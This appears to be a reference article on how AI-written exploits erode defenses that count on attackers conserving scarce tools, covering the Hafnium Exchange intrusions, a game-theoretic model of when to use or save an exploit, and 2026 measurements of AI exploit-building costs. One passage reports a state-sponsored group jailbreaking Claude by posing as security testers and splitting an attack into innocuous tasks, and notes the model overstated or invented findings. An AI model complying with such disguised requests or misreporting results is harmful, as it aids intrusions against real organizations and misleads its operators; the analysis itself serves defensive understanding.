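# Defenses that assume attackers must conserve scarce tools, and how AI breaks them

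## What does an attacker lose when an attack is detected?

People who break into computers or misuse AI systems rely on tools that can stop working once somebody notices them. A spy agency may know about a flaw in an email program that the program's maker has missed, but the maker can fix the flaw after learning of it. A provider can close a fraudster's account once it detects the fraud. Attackers have burned a tool when they can no longer use it because a defender detected it and responded. How much that hurts them depends on the money, time and skill they need to replace it.

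Many defenses work partly because attackers find it hard to replace the tools they lose when they are detected. If a good tool takes months to build and may survive only one use, an attacker has reason to save it for the most important targets, which gives everyone else some protection. AI systems that write code and text make some of these tools easier to replace, which may weaken this protection. This argument doesn't apply to the many attackers, including some who work for governments, who never used scarce tools. They get in through flaws that became public long ago, with stolen passwords, or by lying to somebody.

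### One intrusion from start to finish

In March 2021 Microsoft announced that a group it called Hafnium had been breaking into Exchange Server, email software that organizations run on their own machines. Microsoft judged the group to be state-sponsored and based in China. According to its *New nation-state cyberattacks* (2021), the group gained access to a server, set up a way to control it remotely, and stole data.

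Hafnium mostly got in with exploits, though it sometimes logged in with stolen passwords. An exploit is code or a procedure that takes advantage of a flaw in software. These were zero-days, a term for both flaws unknown to the software's maker and exploits for such flaws. Microsoft (2021) listed four of the flaws. One let an outsider send requests to an Exchange server while passing as the server itself. Two others let anyone who had got that far write a file anywhere on the machine, and the fourth let the intruders run their own code with system-level privileges.

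Once inside, the operators planted web shells, small scripts that sit on a server and run commands sent from elsewhere. They used these to export mailboxes and compress them into ZIP files. Hafnium typically sent its stolen data to file-sharing sites and ran its operations from rented virtual servers in the United States.

The operators' only scarce tools were the four zero-days. Nearly everything they used after the break-in was ordinary. They used 7-Zip, a compression program anyone can download, and fetched one of their connection tools from GitHub, a public site for sharing code.

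### How many attackers need scarce tools?

Most state-linked campaigns seem to begin with something much more common than a zero-day. Hagen's *The APT Paradox*, a 2026 conference paper, sorts 60 campaigns active between January 2024 and July 2025 by how the attackers first got in. (An APT, or "advanced persistent threat", is a well-resourced group, usually tied to a state, that pursues a target over a long period.) Five of the 60 (8.3%) began with zero-days, and 24 (40%) began with social engineering, which means deceiving people into giving access. Another 13 began with attacks on websites and network equipment, and six with a compromised supplier. Eight began with n-days, publicly known flaws that usually have a patch which some users have not installed.

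The 8.3% figure has limitations. Hagen collected 74 campaigns from public sources, such as security companies' reports and government advisories, and kept the 60 that met a definition based on the type of actor, persistence, sophistication and targeting. The paper classifies each campaign only by its first successful foothold, so one that began with a deceptive email and later used a zero-day would count as social engineering. Security companies also see mainly their own customers' networks, a bias that Hagen acknowledges, and the stealthiest campaigns may never be reported publicly.

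The data also has smaller problems. Three of the 60 campaigns are labeled "Unknown/eCrime", which includes some criminal groups. The counts for entry methods add up to 63, although each campaign should have only one. There are also so few zero-day cases that three more would have raised their share to 13.3%, the same as n-days.

Even so, larger and older collections of reports support the same conclusion. *A Decade-long Landscape of Advanced Persistent Threats* (Yuldoshkhujaev, Jeon and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 1,509 reports from 2014 to 2023 and found that many attacks succeeded without zero-days. Zero-day use peaked between 2014 and 2016 and then declined. The main ways in were malicious documents and spear phishing (deceptive messages aimed at chosen people). *Software Updates Strategies* (2022) cites an earlier analysis of 22 reports that also found zero-days uncommon. The security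 firm Mandiant found that exploits were still the most common way in during 2025, ahead of social engineering by voice. This only partly counts against the pattern, because an exploit may target a known flaw as easily as a secret one, and Mandiant's figures cover ordinary criminals as well as spies.

A small share can still mean many zero-days. In *Look What You Made Us Patch*, Charrier, Sadowski and colleagues (2026) counted 90 zero-days that attackers used in 2025, compared with 78 in 2024 and 100 in 2023.

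Hagen interprets the low share as a sign that attackers save zero-days for valuable targets that they cannot reach by deception, or for cases where lasting access justifies using one. That may be right, but the counts cannot establish it. Attackers might hold zero-days back to avoid losing them, or they might not need them because a deceptive email works. Cheaper exploits should lead to more zero-day attacks in the first case, but might change little for these groups in the second.

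### What each response burns

On March 2, 2021, Microsoft announced the Exchange flaws and released a patch for them. The patch made Hafnium's exploits useless, but only on servers whose owners installed it. The exploits still worked on other servers, and the flaws had gone from zero-days to n-days that many more people knew about. By March 5 Microsoft was seeing several other groups attack unpatched servers.

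An attacker usually loses an exploit gradually. *Options for Persistence of Cyberweapons* (Hall and Rowe, 2018) divides the process into steps: the victim notices the attack, analysts work out which flaw it used, the software maker writes and tests a fix, and users install it. Attackers can keep using the exploit throughout, and the last step can take years. When the makers of a widely used encryption library patched a flaw called Heartbleed in April 2014, some 600,000 websites were at risk. Two months later only half had installed the patch, and in January 2017 a search still found almost 200,000 vulnerable devices.

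A patch does not remove an intruder who is already inside. The US Justice Department's *Prolific Chinese State-Sponsored Contract Hacker Extradited from Italy* reports that hundreds of web shells remained on Microsoft Exchange servers in the United States at the end of March 2021. In April, the department announced a court-authorized operation to clean up hundreds of machines.

Attackers can also lose tools when defenders share what they have detected. On March 8 Microsoft published a feed of indicators of compromise, which are technical traces of an attack, such as a file hash, an IP address or a domain name, that others can search for or block. A hash is a short fingerprint computed from a file's contents, so an attacker whose web shell is on the list can no longer safely use that exact file on any network that uses the list. The loss may be slight. *Indicators of Compromise (IoCs) and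 Their Role in Attack Defence* (Paine, Whitehouse and colleagues, 2023) points out that a trivial change to the file produces a new hash. Attackers find it much harder to change their tactics, techniques and procedures (TTPs), meaning how they work rather than which files and servers they use. If Hafnium altered every one of its web shells, it would still be using the same method of breaking into mail servers and planting web shells.

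Attackers who use a company's AI model also need an account and often a jailbreak, which is an input that gets the model to give help its safeguards are meant to refuse. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes a group that used both. In September 2025 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, detected the group using its coding agent against roughly 30 organizations, with a handful of confirmed break-ins. Anthropic judged the group to be Chinese and state-sponsored. To get past the model's safeguards, the operators posed as staff of a legitimate security firm running defensive tests and split the attack into small technical tasks that looked harmless individually.

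Over ten days, Anthropic banned the group's accounts as it found them and improved its classifiers, the automated filters it uses to spot misuse. The group lost the accounts, but it is less clear whether it also lost the jailbreak, because Anthropic reported no results from trying the same cover story again. The group's other tools were mostly open-source security software, which account bans don't affect.

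Attribution means finding out, and sometimes announcing, who carried out an attack. The attacker loses cover, but a public accusation does not make any of its software unusable. In July 2021, the United States and its partners attributed the Exchange campaign to China's Ministry of State Security, an intelligence service.

### The tool, the time and the people

An attacker who is detected can lose the tool, time, or the safety and freedom of the people involved. AI most directly affects the loss of the tool. Google's *A review of zero-day in-the-wild exploits in 2023* gives the traditional reasoning that the faster defenders find and patch a flaw, the shorter the life of the exploit and the more attackers have to spend. That holds as long as the next exploit is expensive. In one sequence from the 2025 campaign, Claude scanned a target, found a flaw, and wrote and tested an exploit in one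 to four hours, while the human operator spent two to ten minutes on review. The model often overstated its findings and sometimes made them up, so people had to check the results. Still, an attacker who can replace an exploit in hours loses much less when it is detected than one who needs months.

Lost time is harder to recover than a lost tool. Spyware companies, which sell governments the means to break into phones, can lose both when their exploits are exposed. *Buying Spying* (2024), a report by Google's Threat Analysis Group, says each disclosure of new bugs "costs them development cycles", in a passage quoted by TechTarget. According to the news site The Record, one seller promised customers new zero-days if someone patched the ones in use. A customer with that contract doesn't pay directly for the replacement but still has to wait for it. AI can shorten the part of the delay spent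 building tools, but it helps the attacker less against a victim who has changed every password and is now watching the logs.

Attackers who use scarce tools do not even seem to stay in a network the longest. Hagen's *Racing the Patch*, a companion article on the same 60 campaigns, reports that defenders detected zero-day intrusions fastest, after 42 days. Intruders who lived off the land, using programs already on the victim's machines, went undetected for 156 days. The zero-day figure probably rests on very few cases, and both figures exclude intruders who were never detected.

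An attacker can also lose their freedom, sometimes years after the attack. According to US prosecutors, a contractor named Xu Zewei updated a Chinese intelligence officer on his successful intrusions on February 28, 2021. Microsoft published its patch two days later. In July 2025, Italian police arrested Xu at the request of the United States while he was on vacation in Milan. Italy extradited him in April 2026, and several of the charges carry up to 20 years in prison. Xu denies the allegations and calls the arrest a case of mistaken identity, The Record reports. If prosecutors have the right man, he lost something that, unlike his exploits, he could not replace. AI might make such people harder to identify, but it cannot restore their freedom once they are in custody.

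### Stopping, protecting and deterring

A defender's response can stop the attack under way, protect other targets from the same tool, or deter the next attack. Easy replacement of the tool threatens these benefits to different degrees.

An attacker with ten more exploits ready has little reason to hold one back for fear of a patch. In 2014, Axelrod and Iliev modeled this choice between using a tool and saving it by weighing its chances of surviving use against its chances of surviving in storage. The patch loses most of its deterrent value against such an attacker, but it still closes the flaw on every machine that installs it, both to the original attacker and to anyone who comes later. In March 2021, the groups that rushed to attack Exchange servers had not needed to find the flaws themselves, but an administrator who patched on the first day still shut them out.

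Shared indicators mostly protect organizations other than the one that found them. NIST (2017), the US standards agency, describes the aim as allowing "one organization's detection to become another's prevention". Paine and colleagues cite APT33, a group that the security industry considers state-sponsored. British officials and companies circulated a list of nine hashes and email subject lines, five IP addresses and seven domain names, which any organization could search for in its own network. Paine and colleagues, who are practitioners, judge this an effective tool against a powerful adversary, but they don't count the attacks it stopped. The reasoning is still sound, because finding an indicator may take a skilled team a long time, while blocking it takes the next organization almost no effort, and some attackers never change it.

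Banning an account stops whatever the attacker was doing through it, but protects other targets only while the attacker stays locked out of the service. That may not be long if new accounts are easy to get, unless the provider has also learned to recognize the behavior.

Criminal charges, by contrast, help defenders mainly if they deter other contractors. Xu's arrest came far too late to stop the Exchange break-ins, and it didn't fix any vulnerable servers. Brett Leatherman of the FBI said that others who do such work "face the same risk". Cheaper exploits don't reduce that risk, but contractors can reduce it by staying out of countries that cooperate with the United States. Xu's co-defendant, Zhang Yu, is still at large.

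## When does it pay to hold an attack tool back?

An attacker who has a secret way into an important network can use it now or save it for a better occasion. Using it may reveal it, but if the attacker waits, somebody may find and fix the flaw. *Timing of cyber conflict* (Axelrod and Iliev, 2014) models this choice mathematically for an attacker who has one tool and cannot get another. Attackers who can buy replacements have less reason to hold back, because if a tool is detected they can buy another instead of going without.

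### The choice between using and saving

In the model, time passes in periods, such as years. At the start of each period the attacker learns the stakes, meaning how much there is to gain from using the tool now. A war with the target would make the stakes high, and a quiet year would make them low. The attacker can't foresee the stakes in later periods but knows how likely each level is. The decision also depends on three numbers:

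- Stealth (S) is the chance that the tool still works next period if the attacker uses it now.
- Persistence (P) is the chance that the tool still works next period if the attacker does not use it now.
- The discount factor (w) is how much a gain next period is worth compared with the same gain today. Axelrod and Iliev set it at 0.9.

They give rough benchmarks for stealth and persistence. The average zero-day attack lasted 312 days, which suggests that stealth can be fairly high. Over three years, researchers independently rediscovered only about 3–5% of the hundreds of flaws found in the Chrome and Firefox browsers, so an unused exploit for one of those flaws would have had a persistence close to 1. Both values also depend on the target, since a vigilant one notices more and patches sooner. Smeets similarly argues in *A Matter of Time* that a cyberweapon's lifespan depends on the attacker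 and the defender as well as on the technology.

In some models, the defender learns of a zero-day as soon as the attacker uses it. One example is *CyGym* (2025), a framework for simulating attacks on networks. Stealth is still above zero, because an exploit keeps working until the defender patches the flaw.

The attacker's best plan is to choose a threshold, T, and use the tool whenever the stakes reach it. Let p be the chance that the stakes reach T in a given period, and G the average gain when they do. With a higher threshold, the attacker uses the tool less often but gains more per use on average.

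The value of the tool, V, is everything its owner can expect to gain from it, now and later. With probability p the attacker uses the tool, gains G, and still has a working tool next period with probability S. Otherwise the attacker waits and still has a working tool with probability P. This gives:

V = p·(G + w·S·V) + (1 − p)·w·P·V

Moving every term with V to one side and dividing gives:

V = p·G / [(1 − w·P) + p·w·(P − S)]

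Using the tool raises the risk of losing it by P − S. This difference is multiplied by p because the attacker uses the tool only in periods when the stakes are high enough.

### Rolling a die for the stakes

Axelrod and Iliev illustrate the model with a die roll that sets the stakes each period, so they are equally likely to be any whole number from 1 to 6. Suppose P is 0.8 and S is 0.4, so using the tool halves its chance of surviving.

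An attacker who waits for a 3 or higher uses the tool in four periods out of six and gains 4.5 per use on average. The top of the formula is 4/6 × 4.5 = 3. The bottom is (1 − 0.72) + 4/6 × 0.9 × 0.4 = 0.52, so the tool is worth 3/0.52, or 5.77. No other threshold gives a higher value. Using the tool on every roll gives 5.47, waiting for a 2 gives 5.75, waiting for a 4 gives 5.43, and waiting for a 6 gives 2.94.

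There is a quicker way to see why 3 is the right threshold. If the current stakes are s, using the tool is worth s + w·S·V, and keeping it is worth w·P·V. The attacker should use it when:

s > w·(P − S)·V

In the example, the right-hand side is 0.36 × 5.77, or about 2.1, so a roll of 2 is not quite worth the risk but a roll of 3 is.

Persistence and stealth both make a tool more valuable, but they have opposite effects on when to use it. A persistent tool will probably still be there when a better occasion comes, so its owner can wait. A stealthy tool will probably survive being used, so there is less reason to save it. With P still at 0.8, raising S from 0.4 to 0.7 makes it best to use the tool on every roll.

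In this example, waiting for a 3 yields only about 5% more than using the tool every time. The gain is larger when a few occasions matter far more than the rest, which Axelrod and Iliev think is typical of international affairs. They suggest replacing the six payoffs with 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 and 32. With the same P, S and w, the attacker should then wait for one of the top three payoffs, which yields about 24% more than using the tool every time.

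An attacker whose stakes never change has no better occasion to wait for. A criminal who steals credit card numbers can sell them for roughly the same amount this month or next. Using the tool every period is then worth s/(1 − w·S). By the rule above, the attacker should use the tool whenever w·P is less than 1, which is always true if a gain next year is worth less than the same gain now. Axelrod and Iliev conclude that such attackers should use a tool as soon as they can and for as long as they can, and that some terrorists may be in the same position. The fear of losing a tool by using it doesn't restrain these attackers, though the cost of the next tool might.

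### Stuxnet

The model's best-known case is Stuxnet, a computer worm that damaged uranium-enrichment centrifuges at Natanz in Iran. Axelrod and Iliev treat the United States and Israel as the attackers, although neither government had formally accepted responsibility. They judge that the worm had low persistence because it relied on four zero-days, any of which somebody might have found and fixed. (If each had a 90% chance of surviving the year, the chance of all four surviving would be only 66%.) They think its stealth was fairly high, since it avoided detection for 17 months, and that the stakes were very high. All three factors favor using the worm at once, which they say apparently happened.

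Later evidence complicates the story. *Stuxnet 0.5*, by McDonald, O Murchu and colleagues, analyzes an older version of Stuxnet that was circulating by November 2007 and may have begun operating two years earlier. It exploited no flaws in Microsoft's software and spread only through infected project files for Siemens industrial software. It was programmed to stop spreading in July 2009, just after the attackers built the first of the more aggressive versions. Schneier on Security's *More on Stuxnet* (2013), a blog post about Ralph Langner's analysis of the worm, likewise notes that the more complex and stealthy attack came first. The simpler one followed years later, and defenders found it fairly quickly.

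The attackers therefore seem to have chosen how much stealth to give up. McDonald and colleagues suggest that the quiet version did not fully achieve the attackers' goals, and later versions spread in more ways. The model can't represent this choice because S is a fixed property of the tool in it.

The flaws also lasted longer than one might expect of a tool with low persistence. According to Symantec's *Stuxnet Dossier*, other malware was using one of the four in November 2008, and a security magazine published details of another in April 2009. Microsoft patched these two in August and September 2010, after researchers had found Stuxnet. An attacker can keep using a flaw that others have discovered until the software maker learns of it and fixes it.

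Axelrod and Iliev's other cases are also better as illustrations than as tests. The two attribute Iran's hasty attack on the oil company Saudi Aramco to high stakes, and China's everyday espionage, at moderate stakes, to low persistence or to high stealth against careless targets. They say China should have waited to cut off rare-earth exports to Japan in 2010. Nobody measured persistence, stealth or the stakes in advance, so they could have explained almost any timing in one of these ways.

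### A growing supply of exploits

Axelrod and Iliev also considered what would happen if more people looked for flaws. They were writing about the market for zero-days, where a valuable exploit could reportedly sell for over $100,000. Their reasoning also applies to AI if the most powerful systems match and sometimes exceed human researchers at finding and exploiting flaws, as CERT-EU's *AI is changing the economics of vulnerability discovery. Defenders should adapt now* reports.

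They make four predictions. The persistence of each exploit falls, because somebody else is more likely to find the same flaw and sell it to the intended target before the owner uses it. The owner has less chance of keeping the exploit for a major occasion, so they accept lower stakes and are likely to use it sooner. The price also falls, because more exploits are for sale and each one lasts less time.

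In the die example, the paper's table of results shows that if persistence falls from 0.8 to 0.4, and stealth stays at half of persistence, the best policy changes from waiting for a roll of 3 or higher to using the tool on every roll. The tool's value falls from 5.77 to 4.27.

The prediction about price is the least certain because it assumes that demand stays the same, and attackers who can afford more exploits may also find more uses for them. As for earlier use, *Certifying Ghosts* (2026) describes a dataset in which the gap between a flaw's disclosure and the first available exploit has collapsed since 2018. That gap doesn't measure how long attackers hold exploits before using them, and according to the paper, the data do not prove that AI caused the change.

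### What changes when a tool can be replaced

In these predictions, a growing supply shortens the life of the attacker's tool, but an attacker who loses it cannot replace it, as a real attacker could. The following extension, which is original to this reference and not part of Axelrod and Iliev's paper, adds a replacement cost to the model.

Suppose that an attacker who loses a tool can pay c at the start of the next period and immediately have another that is just as good. This is worth doing as long as c is less than V. The attacker then starts every period with a working tool and only has to pay for the ones that failed. A tool fails with probability 1 − S if the attacker uses it and 1 − P if not, and a payment next period costs w·c in today's terms. So:

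V = p·[G + w·V − w·c·(1 − S)] + (1 − p)·[w·V − w·c·(1 − P)]

The average chance of losing the tool is p·(1 − S) + (1 − p)·(1 − P), which simplifies to (1 − P) + p·(P − S). Substituting this and solving for V gives:

V = {p·G − w·c·[(1 − P) + p·(P − S)]} / (1 − w)

To find the best threshold, compare the two choices at stakes s. Using the tool is worth s + w·V − w·c·(1 − S), and keeping it is worth w·V − w·c·(1 − P). The term w·V is in both, so it cancels, and the attacker should use the tool when:

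s > w·c·(P − S)

This is the earlier rule with c, the price of a replacement tool, in place of V. The only reason to save a tool is to avoid losing it, and that loss can't exceed c. As c falls toward zero, so does the threshold, even if the tool is very persistent and using it almost certainly means losing it.

In the die example, an attacker with no replacement waits for a 3. If a replacement costs 3, the threshold is 0.9 × 3 × 0.4 = 1.08, so the attacker skips only rolls of 1. If the replacement costs 1, the attacker uses the tool every period.

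### When does better detection hurt the attacker most?

Suppose defenders get better at noticing attacks and responding, and S falls from 0.4 to 0.1 while P stays at 0.8 and w at 0.9. The table shows the value to the attacker before and after, with the stakes at which the attacker uses the tool in parentheses.

| Cost of a replacement | Value at S = 0.4 | Value at S = 0.1 | Fall in value |
|---|---|---|---|
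| No replacement available | 5.77 (3 or more) | 4.29 (3 or more) | 1.48 (26%) |
| 5 | 9.33 (2 or more) | 4.29 (3 or more, no longer replaces) | 5.05 (54%) |
| 4 | 14.13 (2 or more) | 6.00 (3 or more) | 8.13 (58%) |
| 3 | 18.93 (2 or more) | 12.18 (2 or more) | 6.75 (36%) |
| 1 | 29.60 (any) | 26.90 (any) | 2.70 (9%) |
| 0 | 35.00 (any) | 35.00 (any) | 0 |

The values are much higher when the attacker can buy replacements because they include the gains from every future tool. An attacker would not pay 29.6 for a single tool, since replacing it costs only 1.

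As replacement tools get cheaper, the damage that better detection does to an attacker first rises and then falls. An attacker who can't replace a tool has only one to lose, so even perfect detection can take away no more than its remaining value. An attacker who keeps buying tools pays for a new one each time defenders burn one, so better detection adds to that attacker's spending, and it adds more as the replacement price c rises. Once c exceeds 4.29, an attacker facing the better detection stops buying, and further price increases do that attacker no more harm. An attacker facing the weaker detection keeps buying until c reaches 5.77, so the gap between the two narrows over that range.

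The fall in the attacker's expected gains also overstates how much the defender's other targets benefit. When a replacement costs 3, better detection cuts those gains by more than a third, but the attacker still attacks in five periods out of six. The whole loss comes from spending more on replacements. When a replacement costs 1, the attacker attacks every period under either level of detection.

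By contrast, an attacker with one irreplaceable tool can expect to use it 1.43 times at S = 0.4 and only once at S = 0.1, so better detection prevents about 30% of the attacks. The effect is even larger at a replacement cost of 5, where better detection makes the attacker give up after losing the tool instead of buying another. In this model, better detection reduces attacks when it leads the attacker to wait or give up, and otherwise it mainly raises the attacker's expenses.

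These numbers come from a die, and nothing suggests that real stakes or costs are close to them. The comparison between the cost of a replacement and the gain from an attack still applies to real attacks. An exploit that takes a few hours of an AI system's time may cost almost nothing compared with what an intelligence agency gains from using it, but still cost too much for someone stealing small sums from one person at a time.

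### Attackers who keep using the old exploit

Attackers don't always save tools that are expensive to replace. *The Work‐Averse Cyberattacker Model* (Allodi, Massacci and Williams, 2021) studies criminals who attack large numbers of similar computers. Developing a new exploit has a large fixed cost, while running an existing one costs little. Patches gradually reduce the number of vulnerable machines whatever the attacker does, so the attacker gains nothing by holding a working exploit back and has good reason to delay paying for the next one. In the model, the attacker keeps using the old exploit until it no longer brings in enough profit.

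The study tested this with records from the security company Symantec, covering more than a million computers. It looked at pairs of attacks on each computer and checked whether the later one targeted the same flaw. Repeat attacks on the old flaw were more common until the two attacks were about 800 days apart, when attacks on a new flaw caught up. This fits the theory well, although the data date from 2013 or earlier and come only from Symantec customers who agreed to share them.

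These attackers would update their exploits more often if new ones cost less. Allodi and colleagues note that if the cost of a new exploit falls to zero, their model allows the "all-powerful" attacker that many security standards assume, who can exploit any flaw at any time. Defenders now get some protection because criminals ignore most known flaws. Cheaper exploits would erode that protection, even though these criminals never held exploits back for later use.

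### Punishment and other losses after discovery

An attacker who is caught may suffer political harm as well as lose the tool. In *Better Timing of Cyber Conflict*, Paulson and Griffin criticize Axelrod and Iliev for leaving this harm out, and give the example of the diplomatic damage to the United States after Germany learned of the alleged bugging of Angela Merkel's phone. They also object that the "stakes" are too vague to measure, and that tomorrow's stakes should depend on today's. The first criticism is only partly fair, since Axelrod and Iliev say that political harm belongs in the estimate of gains, although their formula doesn't separate the harm from the gains.

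Paulson and Griffin drop the stakes and the threshold. In their version, the attacker picks a time τ to deploy the weapon. It brings a gain G in every period until the target discovers it, and a loss L (a negative number) in every period afterwards:

V(τ) = (P·w)^τ·G(τ) + Σ w^t·[G(t)·S^(t−τ) + L(t)·(1 − S^(t−τ))], summed over all t > τ

If G and L are constant, the attacker should deploy the weapon at once or never, because waiting brings no better opportunity. If the loss from discovery is too great to justify using the weapon now, it will still be too great later.

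The formula seems to contain a mistake. It multiplies only the first period's gain by P^τ, the chance that the weapon survives in storage, so it counts later gains and losses even if somebody patched the flaw before the attacker used the weapon. Correcting this does not change the "now or never" result, because multiplying the whole value by P^τ does not change its sign. But the mistake makes waiting look safer than it is in their other results. When they rerun the case of Chinese espionage with gains that move up and down in small steps, immediate use is almost never best, whether persistence is 0.8 or 0.2. They infer that persistence is not the main influence on timing, but this finding may be partly due to the mistake.

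The best moment in those simulations is also chosen using the whole path of gains, which no attacker can see in advance. For Stuxnet, for example, Paulson and Griffin find that immediate use is always best when gains change slowly, but only about 35% of the time when they change in larger steps. Because these figures are calculated in hindsight, they don't show whether an attacker should wait at the time.

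Punishment does fit easily into the replacement-cost model. If each use brings an expected punishment of f, in arrests, sanctions or retaliation, the attacker should use the tool when:

s > w·c·(P − S) + f

An attacker with free replacements and an expected punishment of 2.5 per use would wait for a 3, just as an attacker with an irreplaceable tool would. Cheap exploits reduce only the first term on the right.

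### Slow replacements and tools that fail together

The extension assumes that a replacement is ready by the next period, but the search for one may take much longer or fail. As *Demystifying the Mythos or Disrupting Bugonomics?* (2026) points out, a team can spend months without finding a suitable bug, find one that doesn't lead to a reliable exploit, or build an exploit that the target's particular defenses block.

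A delay in replacing a lost tool can matter more than the price of the replacement. Suppose a replacement in the die example still costs 1 but arrives three periods after the loss instead of one. The attacker's value at S = 0.4 then falls from 29.6 to 15.4, because each loss also leaves the attacker with nothing to use for two periods. The attacker starts to skip rolls of 1, and better detection reduces the value by 23% instead of 9%. We can therefore infer little from a low exploit price about how careful attackers will be unless we also know how long they have to wait for a replacement.

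The decision also depends on how many tools a single detection exposes. Researchers first reported Stuxnet on June 17, 2010. According to Symantec's timeline, by mid-September Microsoft had patched two of the four zero-day flaws the worm used and reported the other two. The company that issued the two stolen certificates used to make Stuxnet's files look legitimate had revoked both. If each of these six items cost 1 to replace, the full set would cost 6, which is more than the irreplaceable tool in the die example is worth, so an attacker with those stakes would not rebuild it. Symantec thinks, however, that Stuxnet's makers had probably completed their initial attack by then.

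A large stock of exploits helps only if they don't all fail together. If the attacker found them with an AI model that defenders can also run on the same software, defenders may find many of the same flaws, and the attacker could lose much of the stock without using any of it.

### When the other side is looking too

Axelrod and Iliev consider a single attacker choosing when to strike, and suggest a two-sided version as future work. Schramm, Alderson and colleagues had already published one in 2012, *A Game Theoretic Model of Strategic Conflict in Cyberspace*, in which two countries search for the same flaw in software they both use. The country that finds it can attack immediately or wait and develop a more damaging weapon. If the other country finds the flaw first or catches up, it can patch the flaw or use it to attack.

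While only one country knows about the flaw, it should wait another period if the gain to its weapon exceeds the chance that the rival finds the flaw in that period, multiplied by the damage the rival's new weapon would do. If AI makes the rival more likely to find the flaw, waiting becomes less attractive, which agrees with Axelrod and Iliev's prediction of earlier use. When both countries know about the flaw, both should attack at once.

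Schramm and colleagues conclude that neither side can deter the other in this game, because the first attack reveals the flaw and leaves the victim without a weapon to strike back. But the game has only one exploit, and they note that a large arsenal might guarantee a second strike. If exploits were easy to replace, a country could therefore be quicker to use each one but also have a reason to fear retaliation. The model doesn't show which effect would be stronger. It also assumes that each country knows immediately when the other has found the flaw. Without that knowledge, a country would have to guess how long its secret will last.

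## How much does it now cost to replace a burned exploit?

An attacker who can replace exploits cheaply has little reason to save them, so the argument so far depends on what a replacement costs. For years the best public guide was the price lists of brokers, which buy zero-days from the people who find them and resell them, largely to governments. According to *Demystifying the Mythos or Disrupting Bugonomics?*, the broker Crowdfense reportedly offered $5–7 million for iPhone zero-days in 2024, up to $5 million for Android, up to $3.5 million for Apple's Safari browser and up to $3 million for Chrome.

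Researchers have also measured the cost of building an exploit with an AI model, and most of the figures published in 2026 run from a few dollars to about $2,000. The brokers paid more largely because they were buying exploits that were harder to make.

### What the brokers' millions buy

A single flaw rarely gives an attacker control of a modern phone. Phones run apps and web pages in a sandbox, a restricted area with little access to the rest of the device. An attacker who exploits a browser flaw is still inside the sandbox and usually needs at least one more exploit to get out. Brokers pay the highest prices for a complete chain of exploits that works remotely, on the software versions people use, without the victim clicking on anything and with little risk of failure or detection. The buyer also pays to be the only one who has it.

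Such a chain could stay useful for years. A 2017 RAND Corporation study found that zero-days can survive that long, and the low rediscovery rates that Axelrod and Iliev cite for Chrome and Firefox suggest the same. A government that burned a chain like this lost something that had cost it millions and might otherwise have kept working.

An exploit chain that sells for $5 million may have cost far less to build, because the price also depends on how many sellers there are, how urgently the buyer wants access, and whether a stolen password would work instead. Prices still give some indication of labor. They rose as the big technology companies hardened their products, and people in the trade attribute the rise to the extra time and complexity.

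### Crashes, exploits and chains

Researchers who test AI models count different things as success. The easiest to achieve is a crash, where the model writes an input that makes the vulnerable program fail. Anthropic notes that such a proof of concept shows the flaw is reachable, but not that an attacker could do harm with it. A working exploit gives the attacker something useful, such as the ability to run their own code. A dependable attack chain combines exploits to get past every layer of the target's defenses, and works nearly every time on machines the attacker doesn't control.

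In *ExploitBench*, Lee and Brumley (2026) measured the gap between crashing a program and exploiting it. They gave nine AI models the patch for each of 41 known flaws in V8, the part of Chrome that runs JavaScript code from web pages. They allowed each model three attempts per flaw and scored the models on 16 steps, from reaching the faulty code to running code of the attacker's choice.

The eight publicly available models nearly always reached the faulty code, and the best of them, OpenAI's GPT-5.5, triggered the bug in 27 cases. None of the eight managed to run its own code in the main test, though GPT-5.5 did so once when it worked through OpenAI's own coding tool. Mythos Preview, a model that Anthropic had released only to selected organizations, ran its own code on 18 of the 41 flaws, at an average of $204 per attempt. Those 18 exploits would not have taken over a computer by themselves,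 because Chrome runs V8 inside a further sandbox.

That was in May 2026, and the public models soon improved. In August the Chinese company Z.ai released GLM-5.3, an open-weight model, meaning anyone can download its parameters and run it. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that in Z.ai's own tests, GLM-5.3 trailed only two leading American models on the same benchmark.

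### From a patch to a working exploit

Most of the 2026 measurements start from a known flaw, as Lee and Brumley's did, so they show the cost of an n-day exploit. The largest, *ExploitGym* (Wang, Schiller and colleagues, 2026), covers 898 real flaws in ordinary programs, V8 and the Linux kernel. The model received an input that triggered the flaw and had two hours to turn it into an exploit. To succeed, it had to use that flaw to retrieve a secret that only unauthorized code could reach. Mythos Preview succeeded 157 times. GPT-5.5 succeeded 120 times, at an average of about $35 per attempt.

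Wang and colleagues had switched off standard defenses for this test, such as the randomized memory layout that stops attackers from predicting where things are. When they switched the defenses on and reran the successful cases, Mythos Preview succeeded again in 45 of its 157 and GPT-5.5 in 21 of its 120.

Newer models do better on this benchmark for the same money or less. Tabbit, an aggregator, reports 216 successes for GPT-5.6 Sol in two hours and 293 in six. *DoGNAVY-Exploit* (2026) describes a system of parallel agents built on GLM-5.3 that reached 157 successes at $20.91 per case. An attacker could therefore match Mythos Preview's count from May with a model that no company can switch off.

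The tests on complete operating systems are closer to what an attacker faces. In *Measuring LLMs’ impact on N-day exploits*, Xiao, Abbott and colleagues (2026) tested Anthropic's models on 21 Windows kernel flaws that Microsoft had patched in early 2026. The models had the programs from before and after the patch, some standard analysis of them and Microsoft's public notice, but no source code. Mythos Preview crashed Windows through 18 of the flaws for about $2,200 in total, or about $120 each. With eight of them, it raised an ordinary user to full control of the machine for $15,700 in total, or about $2,000 each. None of Anthropic's other models managed a takeover, though one came close.

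*Aftershock* (Shehada and Qian, 2026) gives the fullest accounting, for Android phones. Shehada and Qian gave GPT-5.6 Sol public fixes to the Linux kernel, on which Android is built, and had it look for flaws that an ordinary app could use to take over the phone. Of 152 candidate flaws, the model triggered 38 and built working exploits for 17, with the phone's normal defenses on. A separate program checked every exploit on a fresh virtual phone. The typical successful exploit took 14.3 hours and cost $321. Including screening and all failed attempts, the cost was $1,692 per working exploit.

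These exploits were also fairly dependable, with a median success rate of 90% across ten trials each, and 15 of the 17 worked at least 80% of the time. The model adapted nine of them for real Pixel phones and succeeded in 12 of 14 attempts. But they all start from an app the victim has already installed, so they supply only the last part of the kind of chain brokers buy.

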